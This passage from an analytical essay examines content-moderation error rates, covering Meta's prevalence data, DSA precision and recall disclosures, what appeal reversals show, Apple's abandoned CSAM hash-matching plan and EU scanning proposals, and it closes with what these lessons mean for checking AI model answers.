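| Q2 2025 | rose | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
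| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | World events |

Prevalence in this category roughly tripled in 18 months. Part of the increase may come from the new labelling, which makes the first and last figures hard to compare. But Meta attributes some of the early rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes, which is direct evidence of the tradeoff Zuckerberg described. Other changes were smaller. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025. Nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, after Meta began using large language models to find what its other systems had missed.

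Better detectors can reduce both kinds of error at once. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that new systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Software bugs can also cause errors unrelated to the threshold. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug briefly more than doubled false positives at the end of 2025.

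Critics doubt that stable prevalence means stable harm. The digital rights group SMEX argues that the figures probably don't reflect what is on Meta's platforms, because the company changed how it assesses violations such as hate speech. If a new rule permits half of what the old one prohibited and measured prevalence stays the same, views of the content still prohibited have doubled.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted abuse in nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta changed its speech rules, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). WIRED's *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026) reports that violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, hate speech from 6,900 to 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900. Meta replied that the prevalence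 of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025.

Both claims could be true, since 30,000 comments are a negligible share of what Facebook's users see. An average over the whole platform can hide a large increase for a small group, just as a low average false positive rate can hide constant refusals of security researchers. The study doesn't show that the higher thresholds caused the increase. The second period covered the start of a new presidency, and Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* notes that Meta was also showing people more political content. But many of the quoted comments disappeared from Facebook hours before the group published its report. If Meta removed them, its moderation had missed comments that violated its own standards.

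Meta now relies on users to report lesser violations, so those reports are in effect the first stage of its cascade, and the system's recall depends on what the company does with them. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported hateful and extremist content to Instagram and found that the platform failed to remove 93% of it. The League's researchers chose the posts and used their own definition of hate, so this isn't a miss rate under Meta's rules. The result still gives reason to doubt that reports can replace proactive detection, particularly in groups whose members all approve of the content and so would never report it.

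### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. A standard template took effect in July 2025 and asks for accuracy, precision and recall. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first results, for the second half of 2025. The last column below follows from the other three:

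| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the cases measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

If all three measures describe the same cases, then

1 − accuracy = share of violations × (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision).

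Facebook can miss nearly half of all violations and still report an accuracy that rounds up to 100%, because almost everything it measured was benign. TikTok's lower accuracy implies that almost everything it measured was a violation. The two companies tested their systems on very different material, so these figures don't show which has the better detector.

TikTok's recall probably doesn't measure misses either. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, the same figure as its recall. TikTok seems to have divided the violations its software removed by all the violations it found, leaving out any that nobody found. YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its software caught only one violation in 670, while its recall for advertisements was 99.96%. Trujillo and colleagues question how to interpret such a gap.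 YouTube may have counted violations differently for advertisements.

Changing definitions also make it hard to track one company over time. TikTok (2025) advertised an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. Six months later, under the new template, it reported 97.6% precision. If the two figures measured the same thing, the share of mistaken removals would have tripled. Even a small error rate affects many people at TikTok's scale. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Drecksler (2026). At the precision TikTok reported for the previous half-year, about 2.3 million of those automatic removals would have been mistakes.

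### Why appeals don't measure false positives

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. That percentage covers only contested decisions, so it is not the share of all removals that were wrong or the share of legitimate posts that were removed.

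Suppose a platform removes a million posts out of a billion, and 100,000 of the removals are mistakes. If 20% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 2% of those whose posts broke the rules, the platform receives 38,000 appeals. If it decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 20,000 removals, or 53% of those appealed. But only 10% of all removals were wrong, and the false positive rate was about 0.01%. If twice as many rule-breakers appealed, the success rate of appeals would fall to 36% with no change in the detector.

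Appeals can set a lower limit on the number of mistaken removals. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, point out that each removal reversed on the original evidence is a mistake the platform has conceded. If a platform with an error budget of 3% makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them (4.7%), it has exceeded the budget, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. This conclusion would fail only if more than 36% of the reversals were wrong, for instance because the platform restored posts out of goodwill.

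When a platform admits missing violating posts that users reported, those misses similarly set an upper limit on its recall. For example, a platform that correctly removed at most a million violating posts and later admitted missing 140,000 had a recall of at most 88%.

These limits work in only one direction, because a platform can reduce its reversals by rejecting more appeals without correcting any mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues also show that comparing reversals with the highest number of mistakes consistent with an audit doesn't work as a check on quality, because an accurate audit's estimate of mistakes also rises as moderation gets worse. Their own method needs a target declared in advance, but the Digital Services Act makes platforms disclose their errors without requiring them to set an error budget.

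### Scanning for child abuse material

Detectors are hardest to use on private messages, because nearly all of them are innocent and a false alarm can expose a family photograph to strangers or lead to a police visit. Suppose people send a billion images a day, of which 1,000 show child abuse. A classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 900 of those along with a million innocent images. Matching images against known abuse material produces far fewer false alarms. When Apple tested its matching system on 100 million innocent images, it found three false matches. At that rate, the billion images would produce about 30 false alarms, though matching would miss every new image of abuse.

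In August 2021, Apple announced a system to detect known abuse images in photos that people upload to iCloud, rather than in messages. The phone would compare each photo with hashes of known images, and encryption would prevent Apple from learning about any match until an account had about 30. A second hash would then check the matches, and a person would look at them before Apple made a report. Apple aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion per year.

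Apple's threshold of 30 matches for flagging an account left a very large margin for error. Apple assumed one false match per million photos, about 30 times the rate in its test. If the true rate were five times higher than Apple assumed, an account with a million photos would average five false matches, but under the Poisson formula its chance of reaching 30 would still be about one in 35 trillion. A threshold of one match would have flagged almost every such account. Apple accepted that the higher threshold would miss anyone storing fewer than 30 known images.

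The formula holds only if false matches are independent accidents. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the hash function from Apple's software and made harmless images that produced the same hash as unrelated ones. An attacker could try to send someone 30 such pictures, leaving only the second hash and the human reviewer to protect the victim. Many critics objected for a different reason, fearing that governments would make Apple search for other kinds of image however low the error rate was. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022.

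Other companies do scan, and police figures give some idea of how often the resulting reports are useful. Most reports pass through the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 of them in 2024 and judged 106,353 (52%) relevant under German criminal law. Irish police received 4,192 referrals in 2020, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They confirmed 852 (20%) as child abuse material and classed 471 (11%) as false alarms. The remaining 68% were neither, so a report that police do not confirm is not necessarily a detector's mistake.

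Opponents of scanning, such as former member of the European Parliament Patrick Breyer, take the German figure to mean that companies report private, legal material to police about 99,000 times a year. Supporters reply that the 106,000 relevant reports cover many crimes that police might otherwise never have heard of, and that US companies must report some material that German law does not prohibit.

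A precision of 52% is high for so rare a crime. If the German reports came from ten billion scanned items, the irrelevant ones would amount to about one item in 100,000. But companies and the clearing house had already filtered the reports, so the figure does not show how many innocent images their staff looked at first. It also combines private messages with public posts and stored files, so it does not show what scanning messages alone achieves. It does not apply to detectors for new images or for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. Those detectors have to judge context, and their error rates are likely to be much higher.

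In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services to scan for all three. The European Parliament's position, from November 2023, would limit such orders to people or groups under reasonable suspicion and exempt end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped compulsory scanning from its version. It backed a permanent legal basis for voluntary scanning, which companies had until then carried out under a temporary exemption. Parliament and the Council opened negotiations from those positions.

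### Removing a post and recalling an answer

An operator of an AI model can use much of this directly. The number of successful complaints about refusals sets a lower limit on the number of false alarms, and a drop in refusals is as poor a measure of accuracy as Meta's drop in removals. User reports are less useful for a chatbot than for a public platform. Strangers can see and report a public post, but a person who has just obtained dangerous instructions from a chatbot has no reason to complain, and no one else saw the conversation.

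Platforms and AI models differ most in d, the share of the harm that happens before a reviewer decides. A platform can leave a doubtful post up for an hour and still prevent most of its views. Once a user has read a model's answer, d is close to 1 for that answer, and a later review can only prevent the next one. The operator therefore has to check the answer before showing it, and few users would wait an hour for a person to approve a reply about chemistry. This is a good reason for AI companies to send doubtful cases to a second model or a fallback instead of a human reviewer. AI agents fall between the two, since an operator can usually undo an edit to a file but can't take back a password the agent has posted in public.
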